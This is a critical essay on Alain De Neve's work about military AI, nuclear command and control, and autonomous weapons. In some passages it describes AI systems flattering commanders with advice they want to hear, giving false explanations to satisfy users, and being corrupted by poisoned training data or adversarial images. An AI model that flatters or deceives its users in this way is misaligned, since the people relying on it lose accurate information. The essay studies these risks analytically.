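# Alain De Neve on military AI and defence technology in Europe

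## Alain De Neve's career and his view of how technology changes war

Alain De Neve is a Belgian political scientist who studies new military technology and how it affects the way armed forces fight and make decisions. He works at the Centre for Security and Defence Studies, part of the Royal Higher Institute for Defence, the Belgian defence ministry's institute for advanced study and research. His papers, mostly in French, state his own views, not the institute's.

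According to *Alain De Neve*, a biography by the Centre for Security and Defence Studies, he took an advanced degree in political science at the Catholic University of Louvain and joined the centre's predecessor, the Centre for Defence Studies, in 2001. His first task was to compare national white papers and defence doctrines for Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union. In the spring of 2003 he commented on the American invasion of Iraq for the newspaper *La Libre Belgique*. Around the same time he co-founded the Réseau multidisciplinaire d'études stratégiques (RMES), a network of security researchers that later produced three books. He still comments in the press, and the centre's profile of him lists a 2023 interview about Finland's purchase of an Israeli missile defence system.

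De Neve explained his focus on weapons technology in an interview that Quoibion (2025) transcribed for a master's thesis at the University of Liège, *La place des intelligences artificielles, en tant que technologies duales*. He said that a student in Belgium could spend years on international relations without really learning what a ballistic missile is.

His early studies include *La spécialisation des tâches* (2003), on dividing military tasks among Europe's armed forces, and *L'espace et les politiques de sécurité et de défense* (2005), on what civil and military uses of space could offer Belgium. His main work on AI is a book-length study, *Les organisations de défense face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), but most of his papers since 2022 concern missiles, space and nuclear weapons.

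### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1990s many strategists, especially in the United States, believed that information technology, precision weapons and networks were producing a wholly new kind of war. They called this the revolution in military affairs, or RMA. De Neve took up the idea early, co-editing *La révolution dans les affaires militaires* (2003) with Balzacq and Colson, and returned to it in a 2011 article for the journal *Pyramides*. As Quoibion summarised the article to him, he argued that the term covers more than technical progress and refers to a structural change in how armed forces conceive, plan and conduct operations, made possible by computing, communications networks and satellites.

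He told her that the article still made the main points well enough, then added some history that is much less flattering to the idea. He traced it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the Americans were drawing lessons from Israel's wars in the Middle East. The idea was that cruise missiles, precise guidance and linked combat systems would shorten the delays in an operation, and that the better-informed, faster side could keep its opponent permanently surprised. *De la RMA à la guerre infocentrée* (Cansell and Desmoulins, 2018) also places the start of the change at the turn of the 1980s.

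Much of the technology already existed, but armed forces lacked a use for it because the Cold War had mostly been a standoff between arsenals, without direct fighting. They found a use in the Gulf War of 1991 and the interventions in Somalia and Yugoslavia. De Neve says, in what he admits is something of a caricature, that the Americans wanted to recycle what they had built for the Cold War and get a return on their investment.

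He also calls the RMA a self-fulfilling belief. Its supporters treated the end of the Cold War as a clean break and assumed that the threat of invasion between states would not return for a long time. He recalls that only the French still allowed for it, in a scenario in their 1994 defence white paper that included a resurgent Russia. The belief had real consequences, though. In *Penser et maîtriser l'innovation*, Fortmann (2013) identifies the RMA and the related idea of "transformation" as the two concepts that inspired American military reform between 1990 and 2011.

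### Wars that pile up

De Neve does not think AI brings a second revolution of this kind, because each new model of war has added to the earlier ones without replacing them. In Ukraine, soldiers fight from trenches along a front that barely moves, while satellites, intelligence networks and AI assemble a coherent picture of the same battlefield. At the same time, Israel is conducting a very different sort of campaign against non-state opponents. De Neve therefore finds it hard to see how one school of thought could bring all these kinds of war together.

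De Neve denies that AI has produced a strategic paradigm, which Braillard and Maspoli define in *La révolution dans les affaires militaires* as a specific conception of strategic theory that follows from a general vision of war. But in the same interview he speaks of technological breaks of a fairly new magnitude, and of machines that pick out faint warning signs human analysts might miss. He thinks theory has failed to keep up because nobody yet knows where the technology is heading, and he considers this failure a sign of maturity. He adds that a new school of thought may come later.

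De Neve's argument from Ukraine is a convincing reply to the enthusiasts of the 1990s, who predicted that new technology would replace older ways of fighting, because armies still use trenches. But technology can accumulate and still bring about a more modest revolution, since a new layer can decide who wins even when every older layer remains. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed which wars the great powers were willing to risk without abolishing infantry or artillery. A static front also doesn't show that the technology on it matters little, since two sides with similar drones and sensors may cancel each other out. Cases in which only one side had the new technology would help settle the question, but De Neve's argument from Ukraine doesn't include any.

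De Neve's earlier work also leans further towards radical change than the interview does. In the 2021 study, he wrote that AI would affect, as never before, how decision-makers perceive their strategic surroundings and reach decisions. He also wrote that AI will look more like a general than a foot soldier. He expects the change to take place mainly in headquarters rather than in the trenches, so the two views are compatible.

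### Why soldiers stay, and what may happen to them

Quoibion asked De Neve about a battlefield on which autonomous weapons have replaced all human fighters. He answered by describing earlier predictions that had failed. After 1945, some people concluded that a few bombers with nuclear weapons would make the rest of the air force pointless. When long-range missiles arrived, air forces resisted them for fear that pilots would become useless. Each time, he said, wars showed how hard it is to do without people.

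His main explanation is political. Somebody has to occupy territory after a military operation, and only human beings can do this in a way that gives victory a political meaning. If the Americans had sent robots to hold Iraq after the 2003 invasion, he tells his interviewer, it would have made no political sense, however good the robots were. He draws on the French general André Beaufre's description of war as a dialectic of wills, which De Neve takes to mean human wills. He also gives a practical reason. An army must produce advanced machines in quantity, maintain them and keep them supplied, and it can't count on always having enough of them at the front.

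So De Neve expects what he calls an infinitesimal evolution, in which the share of technology rises step by step without ever fully replacing people. He allows one exception, a nuclear exchange, in which the human element would itself become almost mechanical.

De Neve's argument from occupation works best for wars fought to take and govern land. Many wars have other aims, such as punishing an enemy, wearing it down or keeping it out, and a defender who only has to stop an advance doesn't need to occupy the other side's territory. The argument also doesn't establish how many soldiers an army needs. An army could cut most of its fighters and still have enough people to raise a flag and run a checkpoint. De Neve therefore makes a good case against replacing soldiers entirely, but a much weaker one against steeply reducing their numbers.

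De Neve expects people to become more like parts of the machine rather than be displaced by it, and this is his main worry. He thinks systems that process and analyse information will increasingly frame what soldiers do and push them to act in a particular way, even though soldiers may not understand how the systems produce their results. De Neve writes in the 2021 study that military engineers used to fit the weapon to the soldier, but that since the computer revolution of the 1970s, planners have also imagined adapting the soldier to the machine so that the machine performs at its best.

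The usual categories of human control do not capture this worry. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that no person is involved. On autonomous weapons, De Neve thinks armed forces will refuse to give up control. But a soldier who approves every strike and cannot judge the recommendations he receives is formally in the loop without having real control over the decision.

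The study describes a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme aims to turn the "black box" into a "glass box", so that a human expert can see why a system chose as it did and how far to trust it, and then correct it where necessary. But according to the study, the most accurate machine-learning systems are almost always the hardest to interpret.

De Neve accepts that a partial explanation of a system's decision is often enough. A bank's system may weigh several hundred variables before it grants a loan, yet three or four may account for the decision. He is more pessimistic about deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most recent AI, because they draw on millions of features that would mean nothing to a person even if the system listed them. A system might also produce a false explanation simply because it would satisfy the user, and a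 soldier under fire has no time to ask for an explanation at all.

The last of these points seems the strongest. The others prove less than he suggests, since commanders have always relied on advisers whose inner workings they could not inspect. They judged the advice by its record and by whether other sources agreed. The loan example supports the same conclusion. A soldier needs some warning of when the system is likely to be wrong. That is a more modest requirement than understanding the system, though it may be nearly as hard to meet in the middle of a battle.

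### A discipline with a military past

In the 2021 study, De Neve reserves the term "AI" for a scientific discipline, which he dates to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Its founders, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, wanted to understand human and animal intelligence by reproducing its mechanisms on a computer. De Neve prefers to call the discipline's products "AI systems". Such a system has sensors that collect data, processors that interpret the data and choose an action, and a feedback loop that lets it adjust to the situation its action has created.

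The distinction is meant to make AI less mysterious. De Neve quotes Patrick Bezombes, deputy director of the French armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine, who suspects that the public controversy over AI would never have started if people had kept saying "signal processing", "data processing" and "automatism". The distinction also stops readers from treating AI, drones and autonomous weapons as one thing, a confusion De Neve finds even among well-informed observers, though much more rarely among soldiers.

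De Neve writes that AI is above all the product of military research, and that it was created for military needs, serves them today and will continue to serve them. His evidence starts with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on feedback procedures to stabilise radar-controlled anti-aircraft guns. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the American military paid for SAGE, a computerised air-surveillance system that analysed information and guided decisions in near real time. The Department of Defense later spent heavily on AI at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, lost patience at the end of the 1960s, and started new programmes in the 1980s.

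This account is fair for the first decades, but it goes too far as a description of AI in general, and the study itself contains the counter-evidence. The aim at Dartmouth was to understand intelligence. De Neve attributes the advances after 2010 to publicly funded basic research, graphics processors and the vast amount of data that ordinary people produce online, with Google and Facebook hiring the leading scientists. He also explains that armed forces find it hard to benefit because their data are classified, scattered among services and poorly shared between allies. Military money funded much of AI's early development, but the recent growth happened largely outside the military. In the interview he comes close to saying so when he names the weight of private companies as one difference between the present technological race and earlier ones.

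### Kurzweil, the singularity and superintelligence

In the study, De Neve most strongly criticises what he calls technological evangelism. His chief example is Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist who predicts that humans and machines will merge within decades. Kurzweil is a leading transhumanist, which means he believes technology will let people outgrow their biological limits. He also expects a "singularity", when machines will equal and then surpass human intelligence. In some versions of the idea, the machines also become conscious.

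De Neve argues that the kind of change war could undergo depends on whether Kurzweil is right. If Kurzweil is wrong, computers alter how people fight. If he is right, the nature of war changes too, because artificial intelligences would fight people or each other, and war would no longer be a contest between human wills. De Neve's later confidence that soldiers will stay rests on the assumption that Kurzweil is wrong.

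In Chapter I, De Neve explains why he doubts general AI. He wrote in 2021 that every existing system was "weak" AI, built for particular tasks, and that winning at chess or Go showed little about a system's ability elsewhere. He also cites a mathematical result that if all problems are equally likely, no single algorithm is better than all others across the whole set. He considers this a major difficulty for believers in general AI, but it is a poor argument against them because the problems people want solved are not a random draw from all conceivable ones. The result would also apply equally to the human brain, which De Neve treats as exempt.

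He also had a more empirical reason. Basic research on machines that reason seemed to him to face an insurmountable obstacle, and he cited the computer scientist Yann LeCun's warning that a new "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, was always possible. In the interview a few years later, he told Quoibion that some people, including LeCun, thought the research was again close to such an obstacle.

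The study's picture of narrow systems stuck short of reasoning no longer holds. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Models have kept improving since. De Neve's case for keeping soldiers still holds up fairly well, because it rests on politics and logistics rather than on what machines cannot do. His fear that soldiers will follow systems they cannot understand becomes more pressing.

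Chapter IV of the study, ironically titled "IApocalypses" (IA is the French abbreviation for AI), discusses warnings about machines that surpass their makers. It begins with Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who warned in 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differ from earlier weapons because they can reproduce themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. It continues with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning of 2014 and an open letter from AI researchers in 2015. De Neve is struck that these warnings came from industrialists, many with ties to Silicon Valley, and leading scientists, rather than from the human rights campaigners one might have expected. He reads their appeals as libertarians asking governments to restrain the technology, "at least in appearance".

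He is more receptive to a less dramatic warning from the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and the AI researcher Frédéric Alexandre, who think the risk begins with people attributing value to machines. De Neve illustrates this with Julie Carpenter's research on American bomb-disposal teams. The soldiers she interviewed denied any real attachment to their robots but admitted feeling sad, frustrated or angry when one was destroyed. People are also more inclined to think a system is superior when they understand it less.

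De Neve also considers a system that has learned in detail what its users hope to hear. It may become a "demagogue", giving advice that fits their wishes better than the facts. He asks what an army would be worth if the systems advising its commanders aimed to please them instead of reporting the state of the battle. This could happen without superintelligence if a commander likes to be agreed with. De Neve conceded in 2021 that the risk was hard to picture concretely, but chatbots have since shown the same behaviour, which researchers now study as sycophancy. This part of the chapter has aged best.

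## Artificial intelligence in military and nuclear decisions

A commander can reject bad advice from a machine if there is time to check it. De Neve's writing on military decisions is largely about how much time commanders have to do this, and how little they would have in a nuclear crisis.

### Uses in armies and in current wars

Most of the uses De Neve lists in the 2021 study are undramatic. AI systems can merge data from satellites, drones and diplomatic reports, test a plan against many variables, translate for soldiers abroad and monitor their health. When one machine has learned something, similar machines can copy it at once, whereas an army has to train each soldier separately. His most concrete example is predictive maintenance, or forecasting faults before they cause breakdowns. The Californian company C3.ai tried this on American military aircraft until December 2019 and predicted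 about a third of the unscheduled maintenance on their subsystems. The Pentagon's innovation unit estimated the possible savings at 3 to 5 billion dollars a year.

De Neve concludes that AI adds hardly any new military functions but makes existing ones much more effective, mainly by speeding them up. He writes that the US Air Force needs about twenty analysts working around the clock to exploit barely 10 per cent of what its sensors collect. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a system on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites. It then found Chinese sites in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, a job that would have taken a human analyst more than 60 hours. The system had more difficulty with camouflaged sites.

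In his interview with Quoibion, De Neve says the Ukrainians have countered Russian jamming of their drones' radio links with an AI system that changes the frequency in real time for both the drone and its pilot. He calls Israel's systems accumulators of targets. They identify possible threats fairly clearly, but they also pile up proposals that soldiers then have to process. De Neve bases this on his reading and on conversations, and he is not sure that AI adds much value there.

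Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. If officers can properly examine twenty proposed targets a day and a system proposes a hundred, they can either ignore eighty, gaining little from the extra speed, or spend a fifth of the time on each. The second option reduces human judgement even though nobody has decided to remove it.

### Hyperwar, flash war and pre-emptive war

De Neve writes in the 2021 study that faster information gives commanders much longer to study their options, but also that AI may leave them almost no time. Both can be true, depending on the opponent. If one army cuts its analysis from an hour to a minute while its enemy stays slow, its commander gains 59 minutes to think. Once the enemy has the same system, waiting becomes dangerous, because the enemy may strike during those 59 minutes. Both sides then use the time they have saved to act sooner, and human review becomes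 the obvious step to cut because it is now the slowest.

In 2017, the retired American general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain named the end point of this process "hyperwar", in which algorithms fight so fast that human decision nearly disappears. As De Neve summarises them, a network of sensors and machines would direct the fighting without the limits of human attention, concentrate force at exactly the right point, remove supply delays and switch weapons between missions instantly. The side with the most autonomous decision systems would win. Close defence already works a little like this. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, calculates the path of an incoming rocket and decides almost at once whether to shoot it down.

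De Neve mostly reports this theory without testing it, although his own study contains a good objection. Allen and Husain assume a complete and accurate picture of the battlefield, but an enemy would try to blind or deceive the sensors that supply it, as with the jamming in Ukraine. An army gains little from acting faster on data it cannot trust.

In the extreme case, a "flash war", automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. The idea is modelled on the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points in about 36 minutes. A large fund sold an unusual quantity of futures contracts, and high-frequency trading programs made the fall worse by selling aggressively too. De Neve points out that ordinary wars contain useful delays. Troops take days to move, and the other side can watch them and work out what they intend. Automated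 cyberattacks would allow no such delay. Stock exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, but two hostile states have no common authority that could halt an escalation between them.

But De Neve also writes that a flash war would involve only computer systems, because there would be no time to use physical weapons. On that description, it could do great damage without anyone firing a missile. It would become a nuclear danger if the attacks disabled warning systems and a government took this for the start of a first strike.

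De Neve is less convinced that states will go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Some analysts fear such a war because the first country to succeed could cripple everyone else's networks. De Neve calls this kind of war pre-emptive, although strategists usually say "preventive" when no attack is imminent. He argues that rivals would probably not detect the breakthrough, and that states have rarely gone to war merely because an opponent was about to overtake them. The point about detection is not very reassuring, because he also observes that governments that did strike first often had no material proof of a weapons programme. A threat that nobody can inspect might frighten them more.

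### Minutes before a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and machines that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. The missiles' flight time limits how long this can take. According to De Neve, an American president would have about 30 minutes after the launch of an intercontinental missile and 15 after a launch from a submarine. Newer weapons could arrive in 5 minutes. Many missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so officers would also have to work out which kind was coming.

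De Neve cites the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that a Kalibr cruise missile covered 250 kilometres in 137 seconds, which cannot be right. That would be about 6,600 kilometres an hour, more than five times the speed of sound, and the Kalibr spends most of its flight below the speed of sound. His wider point about shorter warning times does not depend on this example.

AI can seem to offer more time for nuclear decisions. If a missile arrives in five minutes and people need four to interpret the warning, one minute is left for the decision. A system that interprets the warning in one minute would leave four. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), proposing an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses prepared in advance and direct the nuclear forces itself.

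De Neve shares the worries of Michael Klare, who criticised such plans in the journal *Arms Control Today*. An AI system learns from examples, and the only nuclear attacks in history are those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the system would have to learn from simulations and war games, including any mistaken assumptions their designers made. Officers might also trust it too much. De Neve cites Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) for the finding that decision-makers tend to treat an AI system as their equal.

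De Neve's alternatives to a dead hand include another way to gain time, which is to have weapons that can survive a first strike. A country with such weapons does not have to answer within five minutes, but its government must be ready to absorb the strike and perhaps lose some of its own members. Missile submarines are so important to deterrence because an enemy that cannot find them knows it cannot prevent retaliation.

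De Neve's most serious argument about AI and nuclear war concerns these submarines, and it also draws on Geist and Lohn. A system trained on sonar and ocean data might detect the traces a submarine leaves, and better analysis of satellite images might expose mobile missiles on land. The country with the better sensors would be tempted to strike first, because it might destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. Its rival would expect this and prepare to fire earlier. Both governments would have less time to think, even though neither had handed any decision to a machine. De Neve thinks China could react this way to American progress.

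This danger exists even if the sensors are mediocre, as long as the rival believes they work well. But the argument had little evidence behind it in 2021 as a forecast of what AI will detect. De Neve relies on the Missouri experiment and an American navy programme that was still being planned. Finding a fixed missile site in a photograph is far easier than following a submarine through deep water.

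### Perimetr, ERCS and SAPE

De Neve (2025), in *Guerre, paix et algorithmes*, uses the Cold War to examine how far states have let machines into nuclear decisions. His main example is Perimetr, a 1985 Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand". He writes that its sensors checked for blast pressure, radiation, earth tremors and silence on military radio channels. If the combined readings indicated a nuclear attack, a command rocket carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead would take off and send a prerecorded launch order to the surviving missile silos. This would let the Soviet Union retaliate even if a first strike had killed its entire leadership.

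De Neve seems to contradict himself about whether a human made the launch decision. He first writes that Perimetr could launch missiles fully automatically if it detected no human signal to stop. Two pages later he writes that the nickname does not prove full automation, because most sources agree that a human operator had to activate the system. Both statements can be true if a commander would switch Perimetr on during a crisis, after which it would launch unless somebody stopped it. The human decision would then be made before anyone knew whether an attack was coming, which is a much weaker safeguard than having a person judge the warning itself. The details remain uncertain, and in the 2021 study De Neve presents part of the sensor system as a supposition.

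De Neve calls the American Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) an equivalent of Perimetr. ERCS placed a radio transmitter on a Minuteman II missile so that the national leadership could still reach its nuclear forces in an extreme emergency. The comparison fits Perimetr's rocket but not the rest of the system, because ERCS, as De Neve describes it, relayed orders that people had given and had no sensors to trigger a launch. ERCS is therefore poor evidence for his claim that automated nuclear decisions are an old idea.

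The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, or SAPE, comes closer to present uses of AI. At the end of the 1980s the American armed forces tested an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking mobile Soviet missile launchers. Crewed B-2 bombers would have carried out the plans. SAPE could influence a decision through the options it presented to people, though it had no direct control over nuclear weapons.

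De Neve adopts the French researcher Benjamin Hautecouverture's view that, historically, armed forces were generally cautious and repeatedly returned to human control when the technology disappointed them. He adds that, according to open sources, no state planned to let a machine strike first. But one side's caution did not always reassure the other. Soviet officers saw Perimetr as stabilising because no single leader would have to make the final choice in the chaos of an attack, while Western observers saw an opaque system that might escape control.

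### Three false alarms

In November 1979 staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, accidentally loaded a training exercise into a computer, which then reported a massive Soviet missile launch. A check against the radars showed no attack was under way. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth about a dollar caused another false alarm. A telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, with news of 220 Soviet missiles, a number that then rose to 2,200. According to De Neve, Brzezinski was about to alert Carter so that he could order retaliation when another call cancelled the alarm.

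The third alarm came in the Soviet Union in 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, broke with procedure and refused to confirm the alert because he suspected an error. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

De Neve concludes that human judgement is irreplaceable. Petrov's decision supports this conclusion well, but in 1979 a second set of sensors exposed the mistake, and someone had a few minutes to check. American procedure required at least two independent systems to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology, which De Neve says the Soviets did not always apply. An AI system could weaken this protection if it merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, because an officer would no longer have a separate source to compare it with.

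Another officer might have obeyed the machine in 1983. In the 2021 study, De Neve cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, which showed how far people will go in obeying an authority they consider legitimate. An officer placed between automated warning and launch systems could likewise defer to the machines and have only a formal role in the decision.

### How a warning system can fail

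De Neve describes several ways in which AI could mislead a government during a crisis. One is overfitting, when a model learns coincidences in its training data as well as the real pattern. For example, a system trained on twelve past invasions, all of which began after the attacker cancelled its officers' leave, may recognise all twelve but miss a thirteenth because the attacker did not cancel leave.

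The opposite error is to mistake ordinary fluctuations or ambiguous signals for a crisis. This is a serious problem when real attacks are rare. Suppose a system catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of quiet days. If one attack occurs in a thousand days, the system will produce about ten false alarms for one real warning. Its designers can make it less sensitive, but then it may miss the attack. Lora Saalman, whose work De Neve discusses in the 2021 study, argues that American officers mainly fear false alarms, while Chinese officers mainly fear missed attacks. The two countries might therefore set the same system differently.

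An enemy can also supply false information on purpose. If a forged video shows a president ordering mobilisation and fifty websites copy it, a system that counts every copy as a separate source will report strong confirmation. Tiny changes to an image can also mislead a system. De Neve gives the example of one that recognised a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence but, after a change of 0.04 per cent to the image, identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

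Data poisoning corrupts a system earlier, while it is still learning. An enemy might slip several hundred pictures of missile launchers under a certain camouflage net into the training data, each labelled "farm vehicle". The finished system could pass all the usual tests and still miss every launcher under that kind of net.

De Neve cites as evidence war games in which senior officials from NATO countries saw deepfakes and poisoned data deceive an AI command system. His source is a 2019 article by Fitzpatrick in the journal *Survival*. De Neve does not explain whether the players used a working AI system or the organisers wrote its failure into the scenario. If they did write it in, we can learn from the games how officials respond to a deceived system, but very little about how easily an enemy could deceive one.

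The last problem is that nobody may be able to see what has gone wrong. An officer with four minutes left reads that the probability of an attack is 92 per cent. If he cannot tell whether the figure comes from radar or from the forged video, he has no good way to challenge it. De Neve repeats his 2021 claim that the best systems are the hardest to interpret. He now says this is "statistically" true but gives no supporting data. The claim is reasonable for images, sound and language, where deep neural networks do best. When the data consist of a few dozen clearly defined variables, simpler models that a person can read often do about as well as deep networks.

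The claim is difficult to apply to nuclear warning because of the lack of data, which De Neve himself emphasised in 2021. Nobody can rank systems by how well they recognise a real nuclear attack, because there are almost no cases to test them on. Armed forces that accepted a system they could not understand for the sake of its accuracy would have no way to measure that accuracy.

### What Belgium and the EU could do

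De Neve argues that AI's effect will depend on how each power uses it and on the law, doctrine and culture around it. He denies that AI is a strategic break in itself. This is a good answer to the idea that hyperwar is inevitable, since a government can choose to keep its sensors separate or leave more time for a decision. It fits less well with his earlier argument about submarines in the 2021 study, where he wrote that instability grows as soon as one of two nuclear rivals masters AI. A peaceful American doctrine would not reassure China much if China believed that its own missiles had become easy to find, because a later president could change the doctrine.

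The article ends with five recommendations. De Neve wants Belgium and its European partners to reaffirm that humans must control nuclear decisions, and to have EU doctrine and NATO's operational frameworks state this clearly. He proposes European standards for explainable and robust military AI, stronger protection against poisoned data and manipulated information, and a permanent European body to study AI and deterrence. He also wants Belgian diplomats to promote an international code of conduct for AI in nuclear forces, although in the interview he doubts that new rules on military AI are feasible.

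Belgium has no nuclear weapons, but it takes part in NATO's deterrence and, as De Neve notes, hosts infrastructure for it. Belgium has little influence over other countries' launch procedures. The proposals on standards and poisoned data seem the most useful, because Belgium and the EU help fund and evaluate military AI and can set conditions for it.

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle for their countries in November 2024. De Neve wrote after both pledges but mentions neither. His wording is also too loose on the harder question of what human control requires. He says that AI must never act autonomously in a decision to use nuclear weapons, but he would accept a human either in the loop or on the loop. Perimetr, as he first describes it, would meet that standard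 as a system with a human on the loop.

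## Autonomous weapons, drones and the law of war

De Neve wants international rules for AI in nuclear forces, but he sees no need for a treaty on conventional weapons that choose their own targets. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. Whether his objections to a treaty hold depends largely on what he means by "autonomous".

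### What makes a weapon autonomous

In a December 2018 lecture, De Neve described autonomy as a combination of four things. Sensors take in the surroundings, software interprets the data and chooses an action, communications connect the machine to people and other machines, and effectors, such as motors, guns or warheads, carry out the action. He added that autonomy is always relative to a task and an environment. A ship's gun may work reliably by itself against missiles over the open sea, where little else flies that fast, but be very dangerous near a civilian airport.

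He sorted existing weapons into air defence systems, sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering munitions. The American Phalanx, a ship's air defence gun with its own radar, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can detect and follow people near the border with the North, but its manufacturer has said it cannot fire without a human. Most guided munitions fly to a target a person has picked, although Britain's Brimstone missile can also search an assigned area for armoured vehicles.

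Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target. Israel's Harpy detects radar signals and dives at the source without human approval, whereas the later Harop can send video to an operator who picks the target. De Neve said in 2018 that some loitering munitions operate fully autonomously.

More surprisingly, De Neve's classification of lethal autonomous weapons also includes unarmed systems. The choice has some logic, since an unarmed drone that finds a target for artillery contributes to the killing. But it makes the category too broad for a treaty, and it is hard to reconcile with his complaint in the 2021 study that people lump different systems together.

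### Would commanders give up control?

De Neve's lecture gave five incentives for autonomy: speed, precision, endurance, range and swarming. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. A machine can watch a strip of ground for days without tiring, and a drone that needs no radio link can fly beyond its operator's reach. Swarms depend on autonomy most of all, because no staff could steer several hundred drones one by one. He set these incentives against military reluctance and culture, cost, and the legal reviews that new weapons must pass.

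By the time Quoibion interviewed him, military reluctance had become central to De Neve's case against new law. He told her that no political or military authority would ever field a weapon it had lost all control over, and that soldiers find the idea unimaginable. But when she asked soon afterwards whether the arms race could push states to use lethal autonomous weapons before they were ready, he said this would "inevitably" happen and that the only question was when.

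The two answers are hard to reconcile. If a weapon isn't ready, its users cannot be sure what it will do, so they control it only in a weak sense. Suppose an army loses half its drones because the enemy jams their radio links just before they strike. It could avoid many of these losses by letting the software finish the attack alone. The commander might not feel he had given up any control, since he still chose the area and the time. He could lose control in small steps like this one, each militarily reasonable.

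The 2021 study has the same difficulty. De Neve writes that the decision to fire belongs to a human operator and cannot pass to the weapon. A few pages later, he expects future procedures to specify when the decision may pass down to the lowest level, "that is to say the robot". In the chapter's conclusion, he concedes that armed forces could drift politically from using today's drones to letting an AI system decide on strikes. Borrowing an idea from Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, he suggests that the technical appeal of such weapons may weaken inhibitions against using them.

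### The comparison with cruise missiles

De Neve's main legal argument is that drones raise no questions that cruise missiles do not. In the interview, he gives the example of the Storm Shadow, a Franco-British missile supplied to Ukraine. If the conditions for a successful strike no longer hold, the missile can abort its mission and find an uninhabited area to crash in. He considers this enough to make it an autonomous weapon "in a certain way", yet nobody asked for a special treaty on it. In the 2021 study, he had invited the "abolitionists", his term for those who want a ban, to explain why cruise missiles were left out of the debate.

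He also distinguishes the drone from the policy behind it. In an armed conflict, an army may use an armed drone if it obeys international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. Outside an armed conflict, those rules give it no licence to kill. What troubles him about the American campaigns of targeted killing is therefore their legal basis, and a piloted aircraft would raise the same problem. He worries too that routine drone strikes could weaken states' sovereignty over their airspace. That sovereignty has not always been secure. At a conference in 1910 France wanted complete freedom of the air while Britain defended national control, and about a decade later Britain changed sides. (The papers on drones in Ukraine from De Neve's institute are the work of his colleague Michaela Brchnelová.)

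All this is convincing for remotely piloted drones, whose pilots can often see the target better than someone launching a missile from hundreds of kilometres away, but much less so for a Harpy. Before launching a Storm Shadow, officers choose a particular building or bridge and can check who is inside and how many civilians live next door. The missile's software determines its route and whether it aborts the attack. The officers who launch a Harpy know only that it will attack some radar in a certain area. If the enemy has put that radar on a hospital roof since the last reconnaissance flight, nobody will weigh the danger to the patients before the strike.

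The closest older weapon is therefore the mine, which also strikes after its users have left and without anyone choosing the victim. States wrote special law for mines, restricting naval mines at The Hague in 1907, and many banned anti-personnel mines in the 1997 Ottawa Convention. De Neve cites anti-personnel mines as an example of a weapon that states have outlawed by agreement, but he doesn't compare them with autonomous weapons, which would have weakened his case.

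### Do autonomous weapons exist?

In 2018 De Neve thought that some loitering munitions were fully autonomous. In the interview he said that autonomous weapons, as people imagine them, do not exist for now. The two statements use different definitions.

Naessens (2025), in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation*, quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition, which covers any system that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without human intervention. A Harpy meets this definition. De Neve's definition in the 2021 study is much stricter. His perfectly autonomous weapon could change its own objectives without approval and reject the rules people had given it. He is surely right that no army would want such a weapon.

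The definition resolves De Neve's apparent contradiction, but it also undermines one of his arguments. People in Geneva are mostly trying to regulate weapons that follow their programming and choose targets without a person, some of which are already in service, rather than machines that rebel against their orders. De Neve's doubts about general AI also matter little here, since a munition does not need general intelligence to recognise a radar signal.

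In *Robots tueurs*, a paper for the Belgian peace research group GRIP, Brabant (2020) agreed with De Neve that "killer robots" did not yet exist, but asked when a treaty would ban them. People who share De Neve's view of the facts can thus draw the opposite conclusion, because a ban is easier to agree on before armies have bought the weapons and planned around them.

He is more convincing when he says that autonomy comes in degrees. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) excluded remote-controlled systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, as well as automatic systems whose programming makes their action entirely predictable. But predictability is also a matter of degree. The Phalanx close-in defence system follows fixed rules, yet its crew cannot know in advance everything that will fly past. Naessens treats such systems as a separate category, although they seem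 to fit the wording of the Red Cross definition when they run automatically.

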